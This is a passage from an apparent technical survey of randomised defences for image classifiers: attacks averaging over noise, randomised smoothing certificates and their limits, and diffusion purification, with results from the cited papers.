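EOT can also fail because the attacker averages the wrong objective. One detector rejects an image if added noise shifts its class scores too far, on the theory that adversarial examples are fragile. Its designers tried PGD with EOT, which rarely evaded detection. The attack produced images that remained misclassified under noise, but the network was abnormally confident about them, and the detector's statistic is also sensitive to excessive confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead made the class scores match those of an ordinary image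 from another class, and averaged that objective over the noise. This reduced the detection rate from a claimed 71.4% to zero.

A classifier built on a generative model was harder to analyse because it combined four scoring terms with random samples, but only one of the terms mattered. Tramèr and colleagues attacked that term, using 100 samples where the defence used 10, and reduced accuracy to below 5% on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The classifier's noise also made it mislabel unmodified images on 5% to 10% of passes, so an attacker could succeed by submitting the same image repeatedly.

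### The Barrage of Random Transforms

Other designers responded by adding much more randomness. In 2019, Raff and colleagues published the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which applies image transformations drawn from 25 kinds, with random settings and in random order. They reported a robust accuracy 24 times that of earlier defences.

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT because Raff and colleagues could not release their code or trained weights. They tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. All their attacks averaged over the noise but differed in how they obtained gradients through the transformations. Raff and colleagues had trained a small network to imitate each transformation, a form of BPDA. This method reduced accuracy from 88.1% to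 52.3%. Treating every transformation as the identity function reduced it to 36.5%, and using the exact gradient wherever one existed reduced it to 25.2%. The imitating networks did worse partly because each of their output pixels depended only on input pixels within about 11 positions, so they could not reproduce a crop that moves pixels across a 224-pixel image.

Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the best defence of this kind. They used only differentiable transformations, so that bad gradients could not make a weak defence look strong, and tuned the settings for robustness with an automated search. On Imagenette, ordinary EOT reduced the tuned defence's accuracy from 89.0% to 70.8%, while their own attack reduced it to 6.3%.

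That attack made three changes to EOT:

- Ordinary EOT computes the loss for each draw and averages the losses. The new attack averages the class scores first, then maximises the lead of the best wrong class over the correct one.
- It gives less weight to the part of the gradient that passes through the network's residual blocks and more to the shortcuts around them.
- It uses momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier steps, and combines several rates of decay.

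The first two changes reduce the variance of the gradient, while momentum averages the gradient across steps. Momentum alone lowered accuracy to 23%, and the first two changes without momentum lowered it to 51%. The new attack still needed more than 1,000 steps before accuracy levelled off, so 70.8% could have looked like real robustness in a shorter or simpler test.

On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, the tuned defence kept 33.8% accuracy under ordinary EOT and 29.9% under the stronger attack. Some of this may be real robustness, but adversarial training alone achieved 45.3%. Combining the two gave 41.3%, so random transformations again made adversarial training worse. On Imagenette, the combination kept only 8.7%, compared with 37.1% for adversarial training alone. The 50-step attack that Sitawarin and colleagues had the compute to run during training was much too weak against so much randomness.

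### How often attackers need to average

Averaging may have been unnecessary for many of the earlier breaks. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, repeated five of the 2018 and 2020 attacks with only one draw per step:

| Defence | Steps × draws with EOT | Success with EOT | Steps without EOT | Step size without EOT | Success without EOT |
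|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 100 times smaller | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | Unchanged | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | Unchanged | 100% |
| Largest activations only | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 | About 25 times smaller | 98.4% |
| Noise-based detector | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 | Halved | 96.1% |

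Gao and colleagues explain that PGD already averages the noise over its steps. In the earlier example, where a single draw gives the right sign 54% of the time, each step moves a pixel value in the right direction by about 0.08 of a step on average. If the average gradient stays roughly constant, 1,000 steps of size 0.1/255 move the value about 8/255 in the right direction, with a random error of about 3/255. After 50 steps, the random error would still be larger than the progress.

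Gao and colleagues summarise the table as showing that PGD works without EOT if it runs for longer with smaller steps, but only the last two attacks made both changes. The attack on cropping used smaller steps but not more of them, and those on resizing and pruning worked with neither change. The attack on resizing succeeded after just 200 draws out of 12,528 possible combinations. The fourth defence, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer, is not random. Gao and colleagues explain in the appendix that they included it because the earlier attack had averaged over noise that the attacker added. The original evaluations of resizing and pruning therefore failed because the attacks were poor, and the defences' randomness was never much of an obstacle.

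EOT, which averages gradients over random draws of the noise, helps the attacker when the noise is strong. Gao and colleagues attacked ImageNet networks defended with randomised smoothing, aiming for a specific wrong label and using 1,000 gradients per image. With a noise standard deviation of 0.5, half the full colour range, the attack succeeded on 40.3% of images using 100 steps of ten draws each, but on 34.8% using 1,000 steps of one draw each. At a standard deviation of 0.25, single draws worked well given enough steps.

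Rakin and colleagues ran only 100 single-draw steps against PNI, compared with the 200 to 40,000 in the table. A plateau at one step size also does not rule out further progress with smaller steps.

### Robustness and invariance

Noise strong enough to hinder an attack usually ruins a network's clean accuracy as well, so designers retrain the network on noisy images. Gao and colleagues argue that this retraining undoes the defence. They call a classifier F invariant to a random transformation t if

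F(t(x; θ)) = F(x) for every image x and every draw θ.

If the network is exactly invariant to the noise, the defended classifier always returns the same label as the undefended one and has the same adversarial examples. This suggests a trade-off, in which a defence loses robustness as the network becomes more invariant to the noise.

The proof uses a one-dimensional example. Each input is a number x from one of two equally common classes, +1 and −1. Within each class, x follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on the class label. The undefended classifier returns the sign of x, so it is right with probability Φ(1) = 0.841, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An attacker who can change x by at most ε = 0.5 moves each point that far towards the other class. A point from class +1 is then classified correctly only if its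 original x exceeded 0.5, which has probability Φ(0.5) = 0.691. By symmetry, the probability is the same for class −1. Of the points classified correctly before the attack, a fraction 0.691/0.841 = 0.822 remain correct.

The defence adds Gaussian noise with mean 1 and standard deviation σ = 1. This centres the two classes on 2 and 0, each with a variance of 2, but leaves the boundary at zero. Accuracy is ½[Φ(0) + Φ(2/√2)] = 0.711 without an attack and ½[Φ(−0.5/√2) + Φ(1.5/√2)] = 0.609 with one. Retraining moves the boundary to 1, halfway between the shifted classes, and accuracy becomes Φ(1/√2) = 0.760 without an attack and Φ(0.5/√2) = 0.638 with one. A majority vote over many draws cancels the remaining noise and returns the sign of x again.

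| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Correct under attack, among points correct at first | Correct under attack, among all points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.841 | 0.822 | 0.691 |
| With noise | 0.711 | 0.857 | 0.609 |
| With noise, retrained | 0.760 | 0.839 | 0.638 |
| With noise, retrained, majority vote | 0.841 | 0.822 | 0.691 |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness only among points that were classified correctly before the attack. On that measure, noise improves robustness, and retraining and voting remove the improvement. Robust accuracy in the usual sense counts all points, and by that measure noise makes the classifier less robust, while each step towards invariance makes it more robust. Noise appears to help on the first measure because it causes many vulnerable points to be misclassified before the attack, which excludes them from the count.

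Their theorem depends on this choice. They prove it for ε = 1, where exactly half of all points survive the attack, wherever the boundary lies and however many votes the defence takes. The whole trade-off comes from dividing that constant half by an accuracy that rises with invariance. At budgets above 1, noise helps by the usual measure. With ε = 2, it raises the share of all points that survive from 0.159 to 0.240, even after retraining, because the attacker can now flip most points and partly random answers are still correct some of the time.

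The example is also unusual in that its noise shifts every point by 1, and retraining corrects only this shift. Gaussian noise centred on zero, as in PNI and randomised smoothing, would start at the third row of the table.

These points do not make noise an effective defence, because a fully invariant classifier gains nothing from it on either measure, and for budgets below 1 it never raises the share of all points that survive. But the example does not show that a defender must choose between invariance and robustness.

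The experiments raise a similar problem. Gao and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to CIFAR-10 images, then tried to make the network predict a specific wrong label. Retraining on noisy images raised the attack's success rate from 1.1% to 29.5%, but also raised clean accuracy from 14.7% to 77.9%. Before retraining, the network was barely better than guessing among ten classes, and an attacker can hardly control the predictions of a network that responds so little to its input. At a noise level of 0.12, where the network was slightly more accurate before retraining, retraining raised the attack's success rate only from 52.1% to 63.1%.

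Among the retrained networks, the attack's success rate fell from 63.1% at a noise level of 0.12 to 12.3% at 1.00, while clean accuracy fell from 83.6% to 56.7%. Retraining therefore did not remove all the protection, at least against this attack of 100 steps with 20 draws per step. The results for BaRT better support Gao and colleagues' argument. With up to six transformations on Imagenette, retraining brought clean accuracy above 90%, and the attack then succeeded on nearly every image. Gao and colleagues suspect that diffusion purification has the same weakness, but they lacked the computing power to test it.

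### Randomness in standard evaluations

AutoAttack has a "random" mode for randomised networks, which runs two variants of Auto-PGD with EOT. It is the obvious standard test for a noise defence, but Sitawarin and colleagues found it almost useless against their tuned transformations. On Imagenette, it left 88.6% accuracy, compared with 89.0% without any attack and 6.3% under their own attack. AutoAttack's standard set of four attacks, with ten draws per gradient, was slightly more effective, leaving 85.5%.

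One reason is that AutoAttack usually stops working on an image as soon as the network misclassifies it. That saves time on a deterministic network, which will misclassify the same perturbed image every time. On a randomised network, the error may come from one draw of the noise, so the attacker should keep raising the average loss. But early stopping does not explain everything. When Sitawarin and colleagues counted an image as broken after a single error at any point in the attack, the standard set of attacks still left 77.3% of images unbroken, and the random mode left 83.8%.

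AutoAttack therefore gives a much looser upper estimate of robustness for a noise defence than for a deterministic network. This casts further doubt on the small gain that noise and bilateral filters kept under averaging. Gao and colleagues recommend tuning the steps and step size of an ordinary attack before adding EOT, to show how little effort it takes to break the defence.

Evaluators also disagree about what counts as a successful attack on a network whose outputs vary from pass to pass. Athalye and colleagues sometimes required the network to err in all ten of ten passes. Sitawarin and colleagues reported average accuracy over ten runs, and Gao and colleagues took a majority vote over 500 passes in their main experiments. The same adversarial image could fail under the first rule, partly succeed under the second and succeed under the third. RobustBench's original rules avoided the issue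 by excluding such networks, so a noise defence could qualify only if it added noise just during training.

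## Randomised smoothing: noise that yields a proof

Earlier defences also took votes over noisy passes, but randomised smoothing comes with a proof that no small change to the input can overturn a large enough majority. An attacker with unlimited steps can still defeat such a vote, as Dziedzic and Krishnan found, because the proof covers only changes up to a certain ℓ2 length. Within that length, the guarantee holds whatever method the attacker uses.

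### From differential privacy to a tight bound

Lecuyer and four co-authors proved the first guarantee of this kind, for a method they called PixelDP. It adapts differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics about a database. The standard requires enough randomness in the published answer that changing one person's record barely changes the probability of any answer. PixelDP treats the image as the database and its pixels as the records. If the noise makes the network's output private in this sense, a small change to the pixels can shift the class probabilities only slightly, so a class with a large lead remains the prediction. Lecuyer and his co-authors used the method to train the first certifiably robust classifier for ImageNet.

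Li and three co-authors then used information theory to prove a larger ℓ2 radius for the same Gaussian noise. Both bounds were loose, so the smoothed classifier is always more robust than they indicate. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) found the largest radius provable from the class probabilities alone.

Let f be the base classifier, which returns a single label. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give under noise:

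g(x) = argmax_c P( f(x + η) = c ), where η is drawn from N(0, σ²I).

Suppose that f returns class A with probability at least p_A, and each other class with probability at most p_B. Then g(x + δ) = A for every change δ with ℓ2 length below

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function Φ. For example, a standard normal variable falls below 1.28 with probability 0.9, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. The radius grows with the noise level and with A's lead. The theorem holds for any f, including a very large or random network.

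### The worst possible base classifier

The proof is easiest with two classes, A and B. In that case p_B = 1 − p_A and the radius simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The noisy copies of x form a cloud centred on x. An attack δ moves the centre of the cloud to x + δ without changing its shape. The defender knows that f labels at least a share p_A of the original cloud as A, and needs to show that f labels more than half of the shifted cloud as A. Since the defender knows nothing else about f, the proof has to hold even for the f whose share of A labels falls the most when the cloud moves.

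That worst f must still label a share p_A of the first cloud as A, but should include as little of the second cloud as possible. It should therefore label a point A if the point is common in the first cloud and rare in the second. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result from the theory of statistical tests, confirms that this is optimal. The worst f labels a point z as A exactly when the density of the second cloud at z, divided by the density of the first, is below some threshold. For two Gaussians with the same spread, this ratio equals

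exp( δᵀz/σ² + constant ).

It depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. The worst f is therefore a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ.

Only distances along δ now matter, and the noise in that direction is normal with standard deviation σ. For a share p_A of the first cloud to fall on A's side, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p_A) away from x. The attack moves the centre closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖, the length of δ, which reduces A's share to

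Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

This is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which completes the proof for two classes. With more classes, Cohen and colleagues apply the lemma again to show that a rival class's share is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). Class A wins as long as its lowest possible share exceeds this bound, and rearranging that condition gives R.

Suppose p_A = 0.9, p_B = 0.1 and σ = 0.5. Then R = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. After an attack of length 0.3, A's share is still at least Φ(1.28 − 0.6) = 0.75. The share can fall to one half only if the attack's length is at least 0.64.

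The bound is tight because the linear classifier in the proof could itself be the base classifier f. For any δ longer than R, some base classifier with the same class probabilities has a smoothed label that changes. Proving a larger radius would require more information about the network than these probabilities.

A particular network may still be robust far beyond the radius R. Cohen and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which f returns B on a central interval that contains just under half of the noise, and A everywhere else. At the centre, A's majority is so small that R is close to zero. But moving in either direction increases A's share, so no attack can change the smoothed label.

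### Certification by sampling

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their procedure for one image is:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get the candidate label.
3. Use the count to calculate a lower confidence bound p on the candidate's true probability. The bound is too high with probability at most α = 0.001.
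4. If p is above one half, return the candidate label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 needs new copies because the most common label in a small sample is probably over-represented there by chance. Step 4 assumes that a single rival label has all the remaining probability, which Cohen and colleagues found is usually close to the truth.

With this many samples, having to estimate p_A reduces the radius only slightly. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies get the candidate label, the lower bound on p_A is 0.897 and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.63, compared with 0.64 if p_A were known to be 0.9. With 900 out of 1,000, the radius would be about 0.56.

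Sampling limits the radius, though. Suppose all 100,000 copies get the same label. A label with true probability p would achieve this with probability p¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, which equals 0.001 when p = 0.99993. The radius is therefore at most σΦ⁻¹(0.99993), or about 3.8σ, even if f returns the same label for every image. This maximum rises slowly with the number of samples, from 2.5σ at 1,000 to 3.2σ at 10,000 and 4.3σ at a million. Certified accuracy therefore drops straight to zero at this maximum radius. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, list these "certified accuracy waterfalls" among the serious problems of the method.

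Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, but this hardly affects overall certified accuracy. If the measured certified accuracy on 500 images is 49%, the true figure for those images is at least 48%, with 99.9% confidence, according to a formula in Cohen and colleagues' appendix.

### Certified accuracy and the choice of σ

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but an ordinary network does badly under this much noise. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical ℓ2 length of about 28, while the largest certifiable radius is 1.9. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their networks (110 layers for CIFAR-10, 50 for ImageNet) on images with the same noise level they used for certification. The table gives certified accuracy in percent, and the column for radius 0 is clean accuracy.

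| Dataset | σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 83 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 77 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 66 | 43 | 22 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 47 | 34 | 22 | 14 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 |

No noise level is best everywhere. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.00 on CIFAR-10 allows certification at radius 1.5, but costs 30 points of clean accuracy. At radius 2.0 on ImageNet, only σ = 1.00 certifies anything, at 19%. (A summary table in the paper attributes that 19% to σ = 0.50, which the ceiling of 3.8σ rules out.)

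Later papers usually quote the best certified accuracy at each radius, so their results combine figures from several classifiers with different σ. For CIFAR-10, these figures would range from 83% at radius 0 to 14% at radius 1.5. No single classifier achieves both, and a defender has to choose σ before knowing how large the attack will be.

### Better base classifiers

Since the certificate works for any f, researchers can improve smoothing by improving f alone. Salman et al. did this in 2019 with SmoothAdv, which combines smoothing with adversarial training. For each training image, they average the network's class probabilities over several draws of noise and run PGD to lower the average probability of the correct class. They then add noise to the resulting image and train on it. Attackers use the same kind of averaging against noise defences.

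*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) reports that SmoothAdv raises certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 43% to 63% on CIFAR-10 and from 49% to 56% on ImageNet. Salman and his co-authors used extra training data for their best CIFAR-10 results, so adversarial training does not account for the whole gain on that dataset.

Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, extend the theory to classifiers with Gaussian noise in both the input and the weights. Their guarantee bounds the expected error over the whole data distribution under any change within some radius, instead of certifying one image at a time. Both the bound and the radius depend partly on the spectral norm of each layer's weights, which is the most that the layer can stretch a vector.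 They therefore add a training penalty that keeps the spectral norm down by making a layer's weight vectors less similar to each other. (Lipschitz networks, a deterministic alternative, limit the same kind of stretching directly.)

Another option, called denoised smoothing, is to remove the noise before the image reaches the classifier. This lets a defender certify an existing classifier that was never trained on noisy images, without changing it. The most successful version uses a diffusion model, a network used mainly to generate images. To train one, a developer mixes clean images with increasing amounts of Gaussian noise, in perhaps a thousand steps, and teaches the network to estimate the noise in an image at any given step. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

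At step t, the training image is

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · η,

where η is standard Gaussian noise and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. A diffusion model therefore shrinks the image as it adds noise, whereas smoothing leaves the image at full strength and produces x + ση. Multiplying the smoothed image by √ᾱ_t makes the two match, provided that

σ² = (1 − ᾱ_t) / ᾱ_t.

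The defender looks up the step t whose noise level matches the smoothing noise, scales the noisy image accordingly, and has the diffusion model estimate the clean image in a single step. The defender then passes this estimate to the classifier. For example, diffusion models usually represent colours on a scale from −1 to 1, on which smoothing noise of σ = 0.5 becomes σ = 1, so the matching step is the one where ᾱ_t = 0.5.

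*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini et al., 2022) used this method to certify 71% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 without retraining either model, 14 points above the best earlier certified result. Part of the gain over the original 49% comes from a much larger and more modern classifier.

In the proof, f is the diffusion model and the classifier together, so the proof holds even if the diffusion model makes mistakes when denoising. Diffusion purification uses similar models to clean the image but has no such proof.

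### Noise that depends on the input

The highest figures since 2025 come from methods that change the noise or the sampling. The obvious thing to change is the use of one σ for every image, since a network could tolerate more noise on an image it recognises easily than on a difficult one.

However, the proof requires the clean and attacked images to get noise with the same σ. If σ depends on the input, the two images can get different values and the proof fails. Súkeník and colleagues showed that earlier methods with input-dependent σ therefore had no valid guarantee. They also showed that a certificate is valid only if σ varies slowly between inputs, a restriction that becomes severe in high dimensions. Their own method meets this restriction, but in Hong and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10 it certifies 43% at radius 0.5 and 18% at radius 1.0, no better than the 43% and 22% for a fixed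 σ.

Hong and colleagues instead vary the noise across the image, in a method called UCAN. Suppose that colour value i gets noise with standard deviation λσᵢ. Dividing every coordinate by its σᵢ turns this into ordinary smoothing with noise level λ. If R is the ordinary radius, the label is then safe for every δ that satisfies

‖ (δ₁/σ₁, …, δ_d/σ_d) ‖ ≤ R.

This region is an ellipsoid, and the largest ball inside it has radius R times the smallest σᵢ. The guarantee holds if the σᵢ are the same for all images. Hong and colleagues tried a preset pattern that puts less noise at the centre of the image, and a single pattern learned for the whole dataset. Neither improved certified accuracy by much at a given radius, and the preset pattern reduced it on CIFAR-10. The gains looked much larger when they measured the ellipsoid's average width, but an attacker can choose the narrowest direction.

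Their best results come from a third version, in which a small network computes noise levels from each image, along with an offset to add to every colour value. They report 77% at radius 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and 65% at radius 2.25, where the best competitor has 23%.

These figures do not certify the classifier a defender would deploy. Hong and colleagues calculate the noise settings from the clean image and hold them fixed while they consider attacks. A deployed classifier would receive only the attacked image and calculate new settings from it. Hong and colleagues reply that smoothing always depends on the clean input, because the defender estimates p_A there. But in ordinary smoothing only the certificate depends on the clean input, and the classifier is the same for every input.

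Suppose the small network recognises the clean image as a cat and generates an offset that turns it into a standard picture of a cat. The base classifier would then return "cat" under almost any noise, and the certified radius would be near its ceiling. But if an attacker fooled the small network into classifying the image as a dog, the offset would produce a standard picture of a dog, and the label would change. There is no evidence that UCAN's network does exactly this, but Hong and colleagues observe that it generates large offsets to compensate for the high noise levels.

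### Certification without noisy passes

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, try to avoid both the training on noisy images and the 100,000 passes. They run the network once and calculate how small changes to the image would affect its class scores. By treating the network as linear around that image, they convert Gaussian noise in the input into a Gaussian distribution over the class scores. They then use a formula called the Laplace bridge to turn this into a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of class probabilities. They draw 100,000 samples from it, which takes little computation, and count how often the candidate class has the highest probability. This count goes into the usual confidence bound and radius formula.

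This takes 0.7 seconds per image on CIFAR-10, compared with 9.8 for standard smoothing. Lin and colleagues report certified accuracies of 85.4% at radius 0 and 75.2% at radius 1.0, both at σ = 0.5.

Lin and colleagues' own results contradict this. A radius of 1.0 at σ = 0.5 requires p_A to be at least Φ(2) = 0.977. Their method implies that 75.2% of images meet this condition on a network trained without noise. But when they ran standard smoothing on such a network, using real noisy images, they certified 0.0% of images at radius 1.0 and only 8.4% at radius 0. A direct count over 100,000 samples is very unlikely to put a probability of 0.977 below one half.

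The error most likely comes from treating the network as linear, which is reasonable for small changes but not for noise with a typical length of 28. The confidence bound accounts for randomness in the Dirichlet draws but not for the error in the approximation. Lin and colleagues prove that the Dirichlet distribution is close to the one it replaces when the class scores vary little, but their result does not cover the linear step and is not used to calculate the radius.

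The table gives certified accuracy in percent. All rows except the last come from Hong and colleagues' comparison, which takes the best reported result at each radius.

| Method | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | CIFAR-10, radius 1.0 | CIFAR-10, radius 2.0 | ImageNet, radius 0.5 | ImageNet, radius 1.0 | ImageNet, radius 2.0 | Proof covers the classifier in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 43 | 22 | 7 | 49 | 37 | 19 | Yes |
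| SmoothAdv | 63 | 37 | 18 | 56 | 45 | 28 | Yes |
| Better of two denoising methods | 66 | 44 | 22 | 59 | 48 | 31 | Yes |
| UCAN, noise chosen per image | 81 | 77 | 68 | 62 | 58 | 50 | No |
| Laplace bridge, σ = 0.5 | 81 | 75 | Not reported | 58 | 47 | Not reported | No |

Without the last two rows, progress since 2019 looks much slower, especially on CIFAR-10. The comparison also omits the 71% that Carlini et al. certified on ImageNet at radius 0.5, higher than any figure in that column.

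### Cost and abstention

Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image, using 100,000 samples per image on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. At that rate, certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about 42 hours. They certified only 500 ImageNet images. Lin and colleagues needed over 11 minutes per CIFAR-10 image on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, even with a small network. Diffusion denoising adds a pass through another large model for every sample.

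Voráček (2024) offers a safer way to save time than the Laplace bridge, using a more efficient statistical test and a running confidence bound. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, this method cut the time per CIFAR-10 image from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds, with nearly the same certified accuracy as standard smoothing (40.9% against 41.4% at radius 0.5).

A defender who only wants a label needs far fewer samples. Cohen and colleagues use a separate procedure that returns the most common label if it is clearly ahead of the runner-up, and abstains otherwise. With 100 samples at σ = 0.25, it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image, labelled 65% of images correctly and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 samples, it labelled 69% correctly and abstained on 1%. The smoothed classifier would have misclassified most of the images on which the procedure abstained with 100 samples.

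Attackers can exploit abstention. The certificate guarantees that the correct label keeps the largest share of the vote, but its lead may become too small for a limited sample to detect. An attacker can therefore make the classifier abstain most of the time by staying inside the certified radius and reducing the correct label's share to just over one half. Cohen and colleagues point out that a defender could instead certify a smaller radius within which the lead stays above some margin.

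### ℓ∞ budgets in high dimensions

An attacker who can change each of d colour values by up to ε can produce a total change with an ℓ2 length of up to ε√d. Covering the standard ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 therefore requires a certified ℓ2 radius of 1.74. In Hong and colleagues' ℓ2 comparison, standard smoothing certifies 9% of images at radius 1.75, and SmoothAdv certifies 25%.

The same paper also gives a direct ℓ∞ figure of 25% for standard smoothing at 8/255, which seems to be a conversion mistake. The paper's six ℓ∞ figures for this method closely follow the method's ℓ2 results at 32 times the ℓ∞ budget. Since 32 is the square root of 1,024, the number of pixels, the conversion probably left out the three colour values in each pixel.

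The problem is worse for larger images. At 224 by 224 pixels, an ImageNet image has 150,528 values, so covering an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. Cohen and colleagues certify 49% accuracy at radius 0.5, which covers ℓ∞ changes of only about a third of one colour level.

Three papers from 2020 investigated whether a different noise distribution could avoid this. Yang and co-authors proved that smoothing cannot certify useful accuracy against ℓ∞ changes much larger than the order of 1/√d if the certificate uses only the label probabilities under noise. Blum, Dick, Manoj and Zhang proved that noise must have a standard deviation of order ε√d in nearly all pixels to certify an ℓ∞ radius of ε for every base classifier. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* shows that if the noise is independent for each value with variance σ², the largest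 certifiable ℓ∞ radius again shrinks as 1/√d for a fixed σ.

An attacker can coordinate the changes to an image's values, while independent noise partly cancels out. In the direction of the attack, Gaussian noise has standard deviation σ regardless of the number of values, d. An ℓ∞ attack of size ε can move the image by ε√d in that direction, so σ has to grow with √d to protect against the same ε. On CIFAR-10, certifying a budget of 8/255 with a p_A of 0.99 requires σ = 0.75, three quarters of the full colour range.

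The limit also applies to some certificates whose formulas do not contain d. Hong and colleagues list one for noise whose density falls exponentially with its largest coordinate. Its ℓ∞ radius is λ · log(1/(2(1 − p_A))), where λ sets the scale of the noise. To keep the standard deviation of the noise on each colour value at 0.5, λ must be roughly 0.87/d. On CIFAR-10 with p_A = 0.9, the certified radius is then about 0.1/255, compared with 2.9/255 for Gaussian noise.

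The theorems apply to certificates that use only the class probabilities, so extra information about the base classifier might allow a larger radius. They also limit the radius only relative to the noise, and Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images can tolerate more noise before their content becomes unrecognisable. If that tolerance grew with √d, the ℓ∞ radius would not shrink as images get larger. So far the gain has been too small to prevent the shrinkage. On ImageNet, σ = 1.00 lowers clean accuracy to 44%, and even a unanimous vote at that noise level certifies an ℓ∞ radius of only about 2.5/255.

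### Language and vision-language models

Smoothing does not require Gaussian noise or continuous inputs, as *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) points out. Words cannot be changed by small amounts as colours can, so methods for language classifiers usually mask or replace words at random, and the certificate limits which words, or how many, an attacker may change. SAFER, by Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), replaces words with random synonyms and certifies that the label survives any substitution of synonyms. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, by Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), keeps Gaussian noise for models that answer questions about an image. The method adds noise to the image, leaves the text unchanged and uses a second language model to sort the answers, either into harmful and harmless or into groups with the same meaning. The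 largest group determines the result, and the usual ℓ2 radius applies to changes in the image. The guarantee does not cover changes to the text, and it depends on the second model. If that model errs at a rate e in both directions and puts a share q of the answers in the largest group, the true share is (q − e)/(1 − 2e). This is at least q when q is above one half and e is below it, so Seferis and colleagues conclude that the radius stays valid even if e is unknown. That conclusion can fail if the model makes one kind of error more often than the other. For example, if two thirds of the answers are harmful, and the second model labels 40% of those as harmless but never makes the opposite mistake, it will count 60% of all answers as harmless and the procedure will certify the wrong verdict.

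## Diffusion purification: adding noise and then removing it

A diffusion purifier adds Gaussian noise to the incoming image, uses a diffusion model to remove the noise in many small steps, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The attacker's perturbation is supposed to disappear along with the noise. Denoised smoothing also puts a diffusion model before a classifier, but it removes the noise in one step and takes a vote over enough noisy copies of the image to support a certificate. Purification has no certificate, so the case for it depends entirely on the strength of the attacks used to test it.

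### How DiffPure works

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, the first purifier to run a diffusion model both forwards and backwards. It handles an image in four steps:

1. Choose a time t* between 0 (no noise) and 1 (pure noise).
2. Shrink the image and add noise up to that time, as in the diffusion model's training.
3. Run the diffusion model backwards from t* to 0. Each step removes some of the estimated noise and adds a little fresh noise. With a step size of 0.001, t* = 0.1 takes 100 steps.
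4. Classify the result.

Neither network needs retraining or has to see an adversarial example, so the defence is not tied to one kind of attack.

Energy-based purifiers, which came earlier, use a network that gives natural-looking images a low energy. They move the input towards lower energy in small, noisy steps. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu's version kept 54.90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under BPDA with EOT, compared with 81.40% for DiffPure.

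The choice of t* is a compromise. Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and adversarial images move closer together as noise increases, which favours a large t*. But the proof also applies to any two sets of images, including cats and dogs, so too much noise removes the information the classifier uses to tell them apart. In their experiments, clean accuracy fell steadily as t* rose, while robust accuracy first rose and then fell. For their main ℓ∞ tests, they set t* to 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.15 on ImageNet.

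On CIFAR-10, t* = 0.1 corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of about 43 levels on the 0–255 scale, while the attacker can change each value by only 8. As with randomised smoothing, however, a coordinated attack can outweigh the noise. On a 0–1 scale, the attack can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, while the noise in its direction has a standard deviation of only 0.17. The diffusion model therefore still has to remove the perturbation.

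A second theorem bounds the distance between the purified image x̂ and the clean original x. With high probability,

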